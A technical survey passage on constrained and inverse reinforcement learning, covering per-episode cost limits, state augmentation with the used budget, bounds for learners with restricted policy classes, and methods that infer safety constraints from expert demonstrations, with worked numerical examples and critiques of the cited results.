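A limit on expected cost never requires memory. The formula that turns an occupancy measure into a memoryless policy also works on the occupancy measure of an expert who remembers the past. The resulting policy has the same expected reward and cost as the expert's.

This no longer holds when the limit applies to each episode separately. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies agents whose accumulated cost must stay within a budget at every moment of every episode. If costs are never negative, this is the same as a limit on each episode's total cost. A car that starts each trip with a full tank has such a limit, because it cannot burn more than one tank without refuelling, even if it burns less on average.

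Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step the agent takes either a safe or a risky action, with a limit of one risky action per episode. The expert takes exactly one risky action and chooses at random whether to take it first or second, so it takes the risky action half the time at each step. A memoryless learner, whose policy may depend on the current step but not on its earlier actions, can match these frequencies only by choosing between the two actions independently and with equal probability at each step.

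| Risky steps in the episode | Expert | Memoryless learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |

The expert and the learner both average one risky step per episode, so the learner satisfies an expected-cost limit of 1 but breaks the per-episode limit in a quarter of episodes. The policy error is zero because it compares action probabilities at each step and ignores what happened earlier. The problem persists in longer episodes. If the expert takes exactly one risky step at a random point in a ten-step episode, a learner that takes the risky action with probability 10% at every step exceeds the per-episode limit in 26% of episodes.

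The reward can change which policy the learner prefers, but none of the learner's policies can make the second action depend on the first. The KL floor for this expert is therefore $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ at $\beta=1$, whatever the reward class.

The memoryless learner can still be safe. If it always takes the risky action first and the safe one second, it never exceeds the limit and takes as many risky steps on average as the expert. However, it cannot vary the order as the expert does.

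When costs are random, a safe policy without memory can earn much less than a safe policy with memory. Suppose the first step costs 1 in half of all episodes, whatever the agent does, and the budget is again 1. At the second step, a risky action earns $R$ and costs 1. An expert who remembers the first cost takes the risky action whenever the budget allows and earns $R/2$ on average. A learner without this memory must never take the risky action, so it earns nothing. McMahan and Zhu prove that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily suboptimal even with one state, two actions and two steps, as in this example. They also show that replacing the per-episode limit with a stricter limit on expected cost can be arbitrarily suboptimal.

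We can tell from demonstrations whether the expert uses memory by comparing what it does in the same state after histories with low and high safety cost. In the two-step problem, ten episodes with exactly one risky step each are convincing evidence, since an expert who tossed a coin at each step would produce them with a probability of only 0.1%. Splitting the recordings into separate state-action pairs and discarding their order destroys this evidence.

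### Adding the used budget to the state

The usual fix is to include the used budget in the state. In the two-step problem, the second step then has two states, depending on whether the agent has already taken a risky step. The learner takes the safe action if it has and the risky action if it has not, which reproduces the expert exactly. This policy is memoryless on the larger state space because the state records the used budget.

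The larger state space also allows rewards that penalise a risky step only when the budget is gone. Hard constraints remain difficult under entropy regularisation, because no finite reward makes an action's probability zero. Suppose a penalty of 5 applies whenever the second step repeats the first, whether risky or safe. At $\beta=1$, the learner then takes two risky steps in 0.33% of episodes instead of 25%.

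McMahan and Zhu prove that this construction works in general. They add the accumulated cost to the state and allow only actions that cannot break the budget at the next step. Any optimal policy for the resulting unconstrained problem also solves the original one. An optimal policy can be deterministic, whereas limits on expected cost often require randomising. An expert who randomises under a per-episode limit therefore does so for a reason other than the limit, such as habit or a taste for variety, and a learner may be able to match the expert's reward and safety without copying the randomness.

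Tracking the accumulated cost enlarges the problem. With whole-number costs and a budget of 20, each state splits into at most 21 versions. With costs specified to many decimal places, the number of versions can become very large. McMahan and Zhu show that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the agent has to solve a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of actions whose total cost fits the budget. If a small overshoot is acceptable, rounding the accumulated cost makes the problem tractable under mild conditions on the size of the costs.

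In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add the remaining safety budget to the state. It starts at $d$, and after a step with safety cost $l$ it changes from $z$ to $(z-l)/\gamma_l$, where $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for safety costs. Dividing by $\gamma_l$ keeps the update rule the same at every step. Once the remaining budget is negative, the agent receives a large penalty $n$ at each step. They prove that for any finite $n$, an optimal policy needs only the ordinary state and the remaining budget. As $n$ grows, the optimal value converges to that of the problem with an infinite penalty, in which exceeding the budget is never worthwhile. In practice $n$ must be finite, and the convergence result does not bound how often the agent exceeds the budget for a given $n$. Because the budget is the starting value of a state variable, one can train a single policy for many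 budgets.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, do give such a bound. Their agent loses $\lambda$ times the total cost of any episode that exceeds the budget $c_{\max}$. Let $\Psi^*$ be the best value without a constraint and $\overline\Psi$ the best value when no episode may exceed the budget. If

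$$\lambda\;\ge\;\frac{\Psi^*-\overline\Psi}{\alpha\,c_{\max}},$$

an optimal policy exceeds the budget with probability at most $\alpha$. If each risky step in the two-step problem earns 1, then $\Psi^*=2$ and $\overline\Psi=1$, and holding violations to 1% takes a penalty of 100 according to this formula. The formula is very cautious. A second risky step earns 1 and costs $2\lambda$, so without entropy regularisation any $\lambda$ above 0.5 prevents violations entirely.

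Jiang and colleagues show that, with slightly different penalties, a policy that is optimal for a given $\lambda$ is also optimal under some limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, or on the expected excess. They do not show the converse, that every such limit has a matching $\lambda$. An expert who obeys a particular limit may therefore not be optimal for any penalty of this form.

Other papers add memory to the state for a different purpose, which is to satisfy constraints on long-run averages. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if an agent tracks its multipliers while it acts, the time averages satisfy the constraints with probability one and the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier updates and $B$ bounds how far any single reward can be from its required average. These guarantees hold only if the agent keeps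 updating its multipliers after training.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds the accumulated violation $z$ to the state. This $z$ rises when the agent exceeds the constraint limit and falls when it stays below it. The agent receives the ordinary reward plus $\Phi(z)-\Phi(z')$, where $z'$ is the next value of $z$. The function $\Phi$ is zero for negative $z$, then rises quadratically and finally linearly, so the penalty for a further violation grows at first but stays bounded. Over $T$ steps all the $\Phi$ terms except the last cancel, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation. This resembles potential shaping, but the remaining term changes the optimal policy.

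They prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost while learning and the total violation over $T$ steps grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. They believe their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one with this guarantee for a broad class of average-reward problems with finitely many states. The guarantee does not limit the violation in any single episode, since an agent may exceed the limit in one episode and offset this with caution later. In a long run of two-step episodes, the coin-tossing learner would have an average violation close to zero, although it breaks the per-episode limit in a quarter of the episodes.

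All of these papers assume that the agent observes its safety costs, and none of their methods learns from an expert. To use their constructions in IRL, we need to know the cost function so that we can compute the budget used so far at every step of every demonstration. A learner could instead condition on the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

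### Lost reward under a restricted policy class

A learner can differ from the expert in more than memory. A self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver, and a robot arm may have fewer joints than a human one. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse how much reward such a learner loses when it imitates an expert whose policy is outside the learner's policy class $\Pi$.

In their setting, an episode has $H$ steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and there is no entropy regularisation. The learner looks for the policy in $\Pi$ that loses the least reward relative to the expert under the worst-case reward function in the class $\mathcal{R}$. At each iteration, their algorithm, GUITAR, shifts the reward function towards one that separates the expert from the learner's past policies, then improves the policy under the new reward function. During policy training, episodes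 start from states chosen in advance, such as states in the demonstrations.

The central quantity in their analysis measures whether the policy class can improve on a policy whenever improvement is possible. Let $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$, meaning how much more reward the learner expects if it takes $a$ once and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, the reward-indexed policy completeness error is

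$$\epsilon_\Pi^{\pi,r}=\sum_s\rho_E(s)\,\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\;-\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\,\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_r^\pi(s,a),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the distribution of states in the expert's demonstrations. The first term is the improvement available to a learner that can choose the best action in every state. The second is the improvement available within $\Pi$. The reward-agnostic policy completeness error $\epsilon_\Pi$ is the largest value of this difference over all policies in $\Pi$ and all rewards in $\mathcal{R}$.

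Suppose a robot packs one object at each step. One object in a thousand is fragile and needs a gentle grip, while the others need a firm one. The expert can feel the difference but the robot cannot, so each of the robot's policies uses the same grip, or the same mixture of grips, for every object. A correct grip earns a reward of 1. If a mistake ruins only the object in hand, the robot's best policy is to always grip firmly. It then earns 0.001 less per step than the expert on average, and $\epsilon_\Pi$ is also 0.001.

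Theorem 3.3 in Espinosa-Dice and colleagues bounds the lost reward when the learner knows the expert's state and action distribution exactly:

$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\bar\pi}\;\le\;H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward, and $\bar\pi$ is the average of the learned policies, which one can run by picking a learned policy at random for each episode.

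The term $H\epsilon_\Pi$ is the misspecification error, the part of the loss that training cannot remove. It depends on the policy class, the reward class and the environment.

The term $H^2\epsilon$ comes from imperfect policy training, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the training routine. Reducing $\epsilon$ to $1/H$ makes the term proportional to $H$ but requires more interaction with the environment.

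The last term comes from the reward updates and shrinks as their number $n$ grows. With 100 steps and 1,000 candidate rewards, bringing this term down to 1 takes about 69,000 updates. A version of the theorem for finitely many demonstrations adds a statistical error proportional to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

The misspecification term grows linearly with the horizon $H$ if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays constant, as it does for the packing robot. It grows quadratically if $\epsilon_\Pi$ grows in proportion to $H$, which happens when a single mistake has lasting consequences. Suppose a crushed object stops the packing line for the rest of the episode. The right grip on a fragile object is then worth all the remaining reward, and $\epsilon_\Pi$ is roughly $0.0005H$ as long as $H$ is well below 1,000. Always gripping firmly loses about 0.055 over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100,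 which is about 90 times as much. If each mistake ruined only one object, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give $\epsilon_\Pi=H$ as the worst case, which makes the term $H^2$. But with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short of the expert by more than $H$ over $H$ steps. The bound is therefore informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is below 1, which is stricter than the paper's assumption that $\epsilon_\Pi$ does not grow with the horizon.

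The size of $\epsilon_\Pi$ also does not measure how closely $\Pi$ can represent the expert's policy. The definition covers every reward in the class, including rewards under which the expert acts badly, so $\epsilon_\Pi$ can be positive even if the expert's policy is in $\Pi$. Conversely, $\epsilon_\Pi$ is zero in the two-step problem if $\Pi$ contains all memoryless policies, because a memoryless policy can choose the best action at every step under any reward that depends only on the step and the action. By the theorem, a well-trained learner then loses no reward, but it may exceed the per-episode limit in a quarter of its episodes.

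### Finding the best available policy

Even if the class contains a policy as good as the expert's, the learner may not find it in reasonable time. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show this using a lower bound from *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023). For any horizon $H$ and any number $C$ up to $2^H$, there are a class of $C$ policies, an expert outside the class and a family of environments for which any algorithm needs on the order of $C$ queries to find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum. Each query can go either to the expert or to a simulator that can start from any state. With 30 steps, $C$ can exceed a billion. The bound holds even if the algorithm knows the true reward and the expert reports the exact value of any action, which is far more information than is available in IRL.

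The construction resembles a combination lock. Each policy in the class corresponds to a string of bits, and one unknown string leads to the full reward. Asking the expert for help in the early steps reveals nothing, because the expert can still recover from any early action and so rates them all equally. The alternative is to learn the correct last action separately for each of the roughly $2^H$ final states. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the best policy in the class earns exactly as much as the expert. The whole difficulty is therefore in finding that policy. The paper also shows that this difficulty would disappear if the expert were in the class. GUITAR avoids the lower bound by assuming that $\epsilon_\Pi$ is small, which is not true of the combination lock.

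The number of demonstrations is a lesser obstacle. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method called STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning) that needs few of them. For each pair of policies in a finite class, it constructs a test function that is $1$ where one policy spends more time than the other and $-1$ where it spends less. It then selects the policy whose averages on all these functions come closest to the expert's. With $M$ recorded state-action pairs, discount factor $\gamma$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

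$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\frac{3D_\Pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\tilde O\Bigl(\sqrt{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)\,/\,M}\Bigr).$$

Here $D_\Pi$ is the summed absolute difference between the expert's occupancy measure and the closest one that a policy in $\Pi$ can produce, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is three times the largest reward difference that the closest policy's occupancy measure allows. Only the second term depends on the data, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, so squaring that number at most doubles the demonstrations needed.

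STILE is impractical to compute because it compares every pair of policies. A class of a million policies has about 500 billion pairs, and a neural network can represent far too many policies to compare this way.

### What the bounds leave out

Both bounds concern reward, but a safety engineer wants to know the safety cost $\Psi$. The proof of Theorem 3.3 limits the learner's loss under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ at once. If $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the reward $1-\Psi$, the theorem also limits how far the learner's cost can exceed the expert's. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains only rewards for reaching a goal, the theorem does not limit the extra cost, and the learner may reach the goal as often as the expert while taking an unsafe route every time.

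Even when the class contains the cost, the guarantee may be too weak. With $H=100$ and $\epsilon_\Pi=0.05$, the misspecification term alone allows five more unsafe steps per episode than the expert takes, so the guarantee cannot establish that the learner stays within a limit of two unsafe steps per episode.

STILE gives more information about safety because its proof bounds the distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, not only their difference in reward. This distance limits how much the two can differ in any cost that depends on the state and action, including costs outside the reward class. Neither bound covers a per-episode limit unless the state includes the budget used so far. For example, the coin-tossing learner has the same occupancy measure as the expert.

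### A constrained learner and an unconstrained expert

Sometimes the learner has a safety constraint that the expert does not. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a person who demonstrates several kitchen tasks, including cooking, to a robot that must stay away from the stove. The expert's occupancy measure is then outside the set the learner can choose from, so the learner cannot match it under any reward.

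In the three-action example, an expert without a limit takes the shortcut and the long path 46.8% of the time each. Suppose the learner may take the shortcut at most 10% of the time and infers a single weight for reaching the goal. IRL matches the expert's 93.7% rate of reaching the goal by inferring a weight of 2.58 instead of the true 2. The learner then takes the shortcut 10% of the time and the long path 83.7% of the time. Its policy error is 0.74, slightly above the 0.69 for the unconstrained learner that imitated a constrained expert with the same reward class. But that learner took the shortcut more than four times as often as permitted. The constrained learner obeys its limit and scores only about 0.01 less under the true reward than the best policy allowed.

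A richer reward class can make this problem worse. Suppose the class has a separate weight for the shortcut, which the expert uses much more than the learner can. Raising that weight always widens the gap between the expert's return and the learner's. The min-max problem therefore has no solution if the weights are unbounded, and with a bound it tends to return a reward that strongly favours the shortcut. The constraint still keeps the learner safe, but anyone who later reuses that reward without the constraint will get unsafe behaviour.

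Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. The expert walks down the first hallway, around the bend and down the second hallway to the goal, and supplies 100,000 state-action pairs. The learner must not enter the bottom half of the maze, so it can only learn to cross the first hallway. The experiment compares three methods that start training episodes in different places. MM, the standard method, always starts at the entrance. FILTER starts from states anywhere along the expert's route, including the part the learner may not enter. GUITAR starts only from expert states in the first hallway. Over five random seeds, restricting the starting points to the first hallway sped up learning.

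A plausible reason is that a learner that always starts at the entrance has to find its way down the whole hallway by trial and error before it gets useful feedback about the far end. Starting partway along the expert's route avoids that search. But starting beyond the bend doesn't help, because the learner will never have to act there. It leaves less time for training in the hallway, and if the policy class has limited capacity, improving the policy beyond the bend may make it worse in the hallway.

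Another of their experiments supports the idea that the choice of expert states matters. In a larger maze without a safety restriction, the learner did about as well starting from states in the expert's short trajectories as it did starting from all of the expert's states, but it failed to solve the task when it started from states in the long trajectories. The states in the short trajectories were closer to the goals.

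The "safety constraint" in the U-shaped maze was a time limit. According to the paper's appendix, each of the learner's episodes ended after 50 steps, too few to reach the second hallway. The learner faced no safety cost and no penalty for approaching the forbidden area, so a faster robot might have entered it. The experiment therefore supports a claim about training speed but does not test whether a learner that imitates an unconstrained expert respects a constraint.

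Expert states are poor starting points for training episodes when the learner needs a different route. In another version of the maze, the expert takes the top passage, which is blocked for the learner, so the learner has to use the bottom one. The two routes share little more than the start and the goal. The expert earns 1.0 for solving the maze and the learner can earn at most 0.9, so a loss of 0.1 is unavoidable. GUITAR started its training episodes from states visited by another policy that already used the bottom passage, and it was the only interactive method that solved the maze.

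That result depended on two kinds of prior knowledge. The researchers trained the other policy in the learner's own maze, so they already had a solution to the task. They also let the learned reward depend only on the robot's horizontal position, because the two routes differ vertically. A reward that depended on the full position might have favoured the blocked passage. The reward class here had to be coarse enough to ignore a difference that the learner could not avoid, whereas an unconstrained learner needs one that can distinguish the safe path from the shortcut.

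## Choosing a remedy: a richer reward, a known constraint or an inferred one

An unconstrained learner fails when it lacks something the expert had, and the best remedy depends on what the designer can supply. A designer may know the constraint, know only which features of the behaviour are dangerous, or know what the task rewards but not what the expert was avoiding.

### A known constraint

A designer who knows the constraint should give it to the learner and use constrained IRL. The reward class then has to contain the expert's own reward, or an equivalent one, but does not have to express a penalty for violating the constraint.

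The drawback is that training is harder, because the learner has to solve a constrained problem for every candidate reward. The usual method, which alternates between training the policy and adjusting the multiplier, tends to oscillate, so *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that damps changes in the multiplier.

The limit matters as much as the cost function. Suppose the expert's limit on the shortcut was 10%, but the designer sets the learner's at 20%. If the reward has only a goal weight, the learner reaches the goal as often as the expert but takes the shortcut 20% of the time, because without a limit it would use both routes equally. If the designer sets the limit at 5%, the learner takes the shortcut 5% of the time. With this reward class, the learner cannot use the demonstrations to correct for the wrong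 limit.

A designer who knows the cost function but not the limit can use the expert's average cost as the limit. The expert's policy is the best of all permitted policies, so it is also the best of those whose average cost is no higher than its own. This works whether or not the original constraint was active. With 100 recorded decisions, the estimate of the expert's 10% average cost has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and any error in the estimate directly affects the learner's behaviour.

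### Known unsafe features

Sometimes the designer can list what might be dangerous, such as high speed or closeness to people, but doesn't know how much of each the expert tolerated. An unconstrained learner can still work if the designer adds these features to the reward class and loosens the bound on the weights. IRL then estimates the size of each penalty from the demonstrations. Including a harmless feature does little damage, since IRL can give it a weight near zero, though each extra feature slightly increases the number of demonstrations needed.

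One can choose the bound by raising it until the learned weights no longer reach it. In the running example, the weights still reach the bound when the sum of their absolute values is limited to 2 or 3. With a bound of 5, IRL returns the same weights as it does without a bound, 2 and $-2.07$, so loosening the bound further changes nothing.

If the weights keep growing with the bound, the expert may be obeying a hard constraint, which no finite penalty can fully enforce under entropy regularisation, or the demonstrations may not include an action the expert takes rarely. In either case, the designer can stop raising the bound once the learner takes the unsafe action rarely enough.

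### Inferring the constraint

Often the task is easy to write down but the constraint is not. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that receives more reward the faster it reaches a goal. The shorter route crosses a bridge occupied by a lion, but the simulator does not include the lion. An expert who takes the longer route looks suboptimal under the known reward, which is evidence that something forbids the shorter one.

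Anwar and colleagues gave inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) its name. An earlier method by Scobee and Sastry added forbidden state-action pairs one at a time, so it worked only on small discrete problems with known dynamics. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of pairs with a neural network, so their method also works with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

Kim and colleagues write ICRL as a game with three players:

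$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}_c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

Here $r$ is the known reward, $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected total of $r$ under the policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal{F}_c$ is the set of candidate cost functions. The algorithm has three nested loops.

1. The outer loop looks for a cost function $c$ that charges the learner's policies as much as possible and the expert as little as possible.
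2. For that cost function, the middle loop adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ until the learner's cost meets the limit.
3. For that cost function and multiplier, the inner loop trains a policy on $r-\lambda c$.

In the running example, suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is the expert's own cost. The first policy does not account for safety and takes the shortcut 46.8% of the time. The shortcut is the only action the learner takes more often than the expert does, so the outer loop gives it a cost of 1 and the other two actions a cost of 0. The middle loop then raises $\lambda$ to 2.07, where the learner takes the shortcut 10% of the time and matches the expert on all three actions. No cost function now gives the learner a higher cost than the expert, so the algorithm stops.

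### Merging the constraint and the multiplier

The game uses $\lambda$ and $c$ only as a product. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) therefore learn the product directly and drop the middle loop. This leaves ordinary IRL with a known reward $r$ and a learned reward correction $\Delta r=-\lambda c$. The learner trains on $r+\Delta r$ and never solves a constrained problem.

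Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the two-player and three-player games have the same optimum if $\mathcal{F}_c$ is a convex cone, which implies that if it contains $c$, it also contains every non-negative multiple of $c$. Setting $\lambda=1$ turns the three-player game into the two-player game, so the three-player optimum is at least as high. Conversely, the player who chooses $c$ in the two-player game can choose $\lambda c$ directly because it is in the class, so the two-player optimum is at least as high too.

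For a general class of corrections, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as $-\lambda^*c^*\in\mathrm{range}(\Delta r)$, where $\lambda^*$ and $c^*$ solve the three-player game. This is again a realizability condition, since the known reward plus the correction has to equal a penalised reward that makes the expert optimal. In the running example, the correction must be able to subtract 2.07 from the shortcut's reward.

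The condition rules out a common design, used by Anwar and colleagues, in which the network outputs values between 0 and 1. That range is fine for ICRL because the multiplier can scale the values up, but a reward correction has no multiplier. If the correction can subtract at most 1 from any reward, the learner in the running example takes the shortcut 24.5% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use an output that can grow beyond 1. Their basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20, which technically violates the cone condition but would leave ample room in the running example.

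Their improved version replaces the clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's trajectories, assuming that a safe expert incurs no cost. This suits hard constraints but biases the result when the constraint is soft. In the running example, the expert takes the shortcut 10% of the time, so the penalty also lowers the cost of the shortcut. With a coefficient of 0.1, the value used in their experiments, the learner would take the shortcut 13.5% of the time.

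Hugessen and colleagues also argue that optimising the penalised reward with the right multiplier solves a constrained problem exactly. For policies, this is true in general only with regularisation, as the two-action example showed.

### How the simpler method performs

Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots: Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker2D, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. Most of the constraints forbid part of the horizontal axis. They trained each method with five random seeds, and each run of their own method lasted 5 million steps. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and the "feasible reward", the reward an agent collects before its first violation. For the ICRL baseline, they used an earlier benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method.

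Four statistics, including the mean and the median, summarise the results across robots. The basic reward correction had a significantly lower violation rate than ICRL on three of the four, but its advantage in feasible reward was not always significant. The improved version had a significantly higher feasible reward on all four and a significantly lower violation rate on three. The evidence is weaker for individual robots. On three of the five robots, at least one version of the reward correction clearly beat ICRL in feasible reward with a similar violation rate, and on the other two the confidence intervals overlapped.

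They also tested demonstrations that included unsafe trajectories, but only on Half Cheetah. Both methods kept their violation rates near zero when 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The reward correction had the higher feasible reward each time, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

These experiments do not show that removing the multiplier caused the improvement, because the reward correction trained its policies with soft actor-critic (SAC) and the ICRL baseline used PPO. Hugessen and colleagues also tried ICRL with SAC, but it performed poorly at all six combinations of learning rates they tested. They conclude only that the simpler method can compete with ICRL. It is also easier to implement, and they had to tune only one learning rate, so it is a reasonable first choice when the aim is to copy behaviour in the training environment.

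*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up on a small driving robot, compares the method with ordinary IRL. The known reward was for speed, and the robot had to learn to keep to the right-hand lane from demonstrations. With IRL and no known reward, it mostly stayed in the lane but hardly moved. With the reward correction, it drove well and, on the larger of two tracks, spent nearly twice as long in the lane as when trained on speed alone. It still left the lane more often than the robots that hardly moved. The learner did better here when the designer supplied the part of the reward that was easy to write down, even though a rich reward class can in principle contain the whole penalised reward.

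### Comparing the number of samples

Yue and colleagues compare how many samples the two methods need. In their analysis, the learner may query any state-action pair for a sample of the next state and of the expert's behaviour. It does this until it knows, to within an accuracy $\varepsilon$, the full set of corrections or cost functions that explain the expert. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most

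$$\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\;\text{ for reward correction,}\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\;\text{ for ICRL.}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The bound for ICRL has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$. Yue and colleagues attribute this factor to the reward advantage, which is how much more reward an action would yield than the expert's behaviour. ICRL has to estimate this advantage to decide which actions the constraint must forbid, but reward correction does not.

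The other constants differ too. With $C_{\max}$ as the largest possible cost and $A_{\min}$ as the smallest nonzero size of a reward advantage,

$$\sigma=\sqrt3\,\gamma\,C_{\max}\Bigl(\frac{(3+\gamma)R_{\max}}{A_{\min}}+1-\gamma\Bigr).$$

If $R_{\max}$, $C_{\max}$ and $A_{\min}$ are all 1, the ICRL bound at $\gamma=0.9$ is about 970 times the other bound. If $A_{\min}$ is 0.1 instead, the ratio is about 93,000. These ratios also depend on the units, because $\varepsilon$ refers to rewards in one bound and to costs in the other.

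Both formulas are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that ICRL needs more samples than reward correction. ICRL might need far fewer than its bound. A proof would require a lower bound for ICRL that exceeds the upper bound for reward correction. Yue and colleagues nevertheless present the difference between the bounds as a finding about the methods.

The ICRL bound also relies on an assumption in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) that either the constraint is hard, or it is soft and the expert is deterministic. This excludes the expert in the running example. It also excludes many unregularised experts, because a soft constraint often requires them to mix two actions.

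### Hard and soft constraints

Anwar and colleagues' method infers the hard constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. It assumes that the expert follows any permitted trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, so forbidding a trajectory that the expert never took makes the others more likely. The training objective also encourages the constraint network to classify behaviour as permitted, so that the method explains the data with as few constraints as possible.

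A hard constraint cannot explain the expert in the running example, who takes the shortcut 10% of the time. Banning the shortcut would make some demonstrations impossible, but without a ban the model predicts the shortcut 46.8% of the time.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers constraints that hold only on average. Its method alternates between finding the policy with the highest reward under the current constraint, which it adds to a list, and adjusting the cost function. Each adjustment raises the lowest cost of any policy on the list as far as possible while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. Policies that earn more reward than the expert therefore exceed the limit one after another, until only the expert's behaviour remains.

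The last policy on the list provably behaves like the expert, provided that no other policy earns the same reward. The practical version maximises the average cost of the listed policies instead of the lowest cost. This is much easier to compute but loses the guarantee, although it still converges in the reported experiments, which include highway driving data. The method also gives less weight to policies and trajectories that resemble the expert's, because otherwise it would be raising and lowering the cost of the same behaviour at once.

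### Matching the expert's safety

Kim and colleagues guarantee safety without recovering the true constraint. For each candidate cost function, they set the limit to the expert's cost under that function. If the true cost function is in $\mathcal{F}_c$, their algorithm finds a constraint under which a reward-maximising policy earns at least as much as the expert. The policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks with further training. The expert does not have to be optimal. Requiring $\mathcal{F}_c$ to contain the true cost function is analogous to assuming realizability in IRL, but it concerns the cost function instead of the reward.

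The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on its speed or its position. When the learned cost function had to be linear in the speed alone or the position alone, the method recovered the true constraint. With noise added to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the learner was as safe as the expert and received more reward.

Constraints learned from a single task are often too cautious. Suppose the expert in the running example is forbidden to take the shortcut, so it stays 12% of the time and takes the long path 88% of the time. There is a 28% chance that it takes the long path in all of ten demonstrations. Forbidding the agent to stay would then make those demonstrations 3.6 times as likely under Anwar and colleagues' model, although staying is harmless. Kim and colleagues explain that entropy regularisation makes this worse,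 because the learner tries every action at least occasionally and the algorithm can gain by forbidding whatever the expert did not do.

Their remedy is to learn one constraint from several tasks with different rewards. If another task rewards staying, its demonstrations show the expert staying, so a constraint that forbids staying cannot explain them. In their largest experiment, the robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. A constraint learned from one goal contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and averaging them, or taking the strictest value in each place, did not work either. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks approximately reproduced the maze.

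The number of tasks needed for good average performance on new tasks of the same kind grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Recovering the cost function itself is far more demanding. Kim and colleagues require as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 144 for the 36-cell gridworld. Their condition uses only differences between occupancy measures, so adding a constant to the cost of every state-action pair leaves every comparison unchanged. Their claim that this many policies make the cost function unique up to scale therefore cannot be quite right.

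Additional tasks are not always available. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and infers a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that probability. A network estimates how much evidence the demonstrations provide that a trajectory is safe. If the evidence amounts to ten safe cases and no unsafe ones, the method treats the trajectory as 81% safe at the 90% level. With 100 safe cases, this rises to 98%. Few demonstrations therefore lead to a strict constraint and a policy with a low reward. If the reward is too low, the designer knows to collect more demonstrations. The approach is attractive for safety but depends on the network measuring the evidence correctly.

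### Results with human demonstrations

A recent benchmark shows that these methods fall short of a careful human. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* introduces SafeQIL, an algorithm that does not infer a constraint. It trains a classifier to detect whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states at the value of a demonstrated action in a comparison state, which makes the agent less likely to enter unfamiliar states for a high reward.

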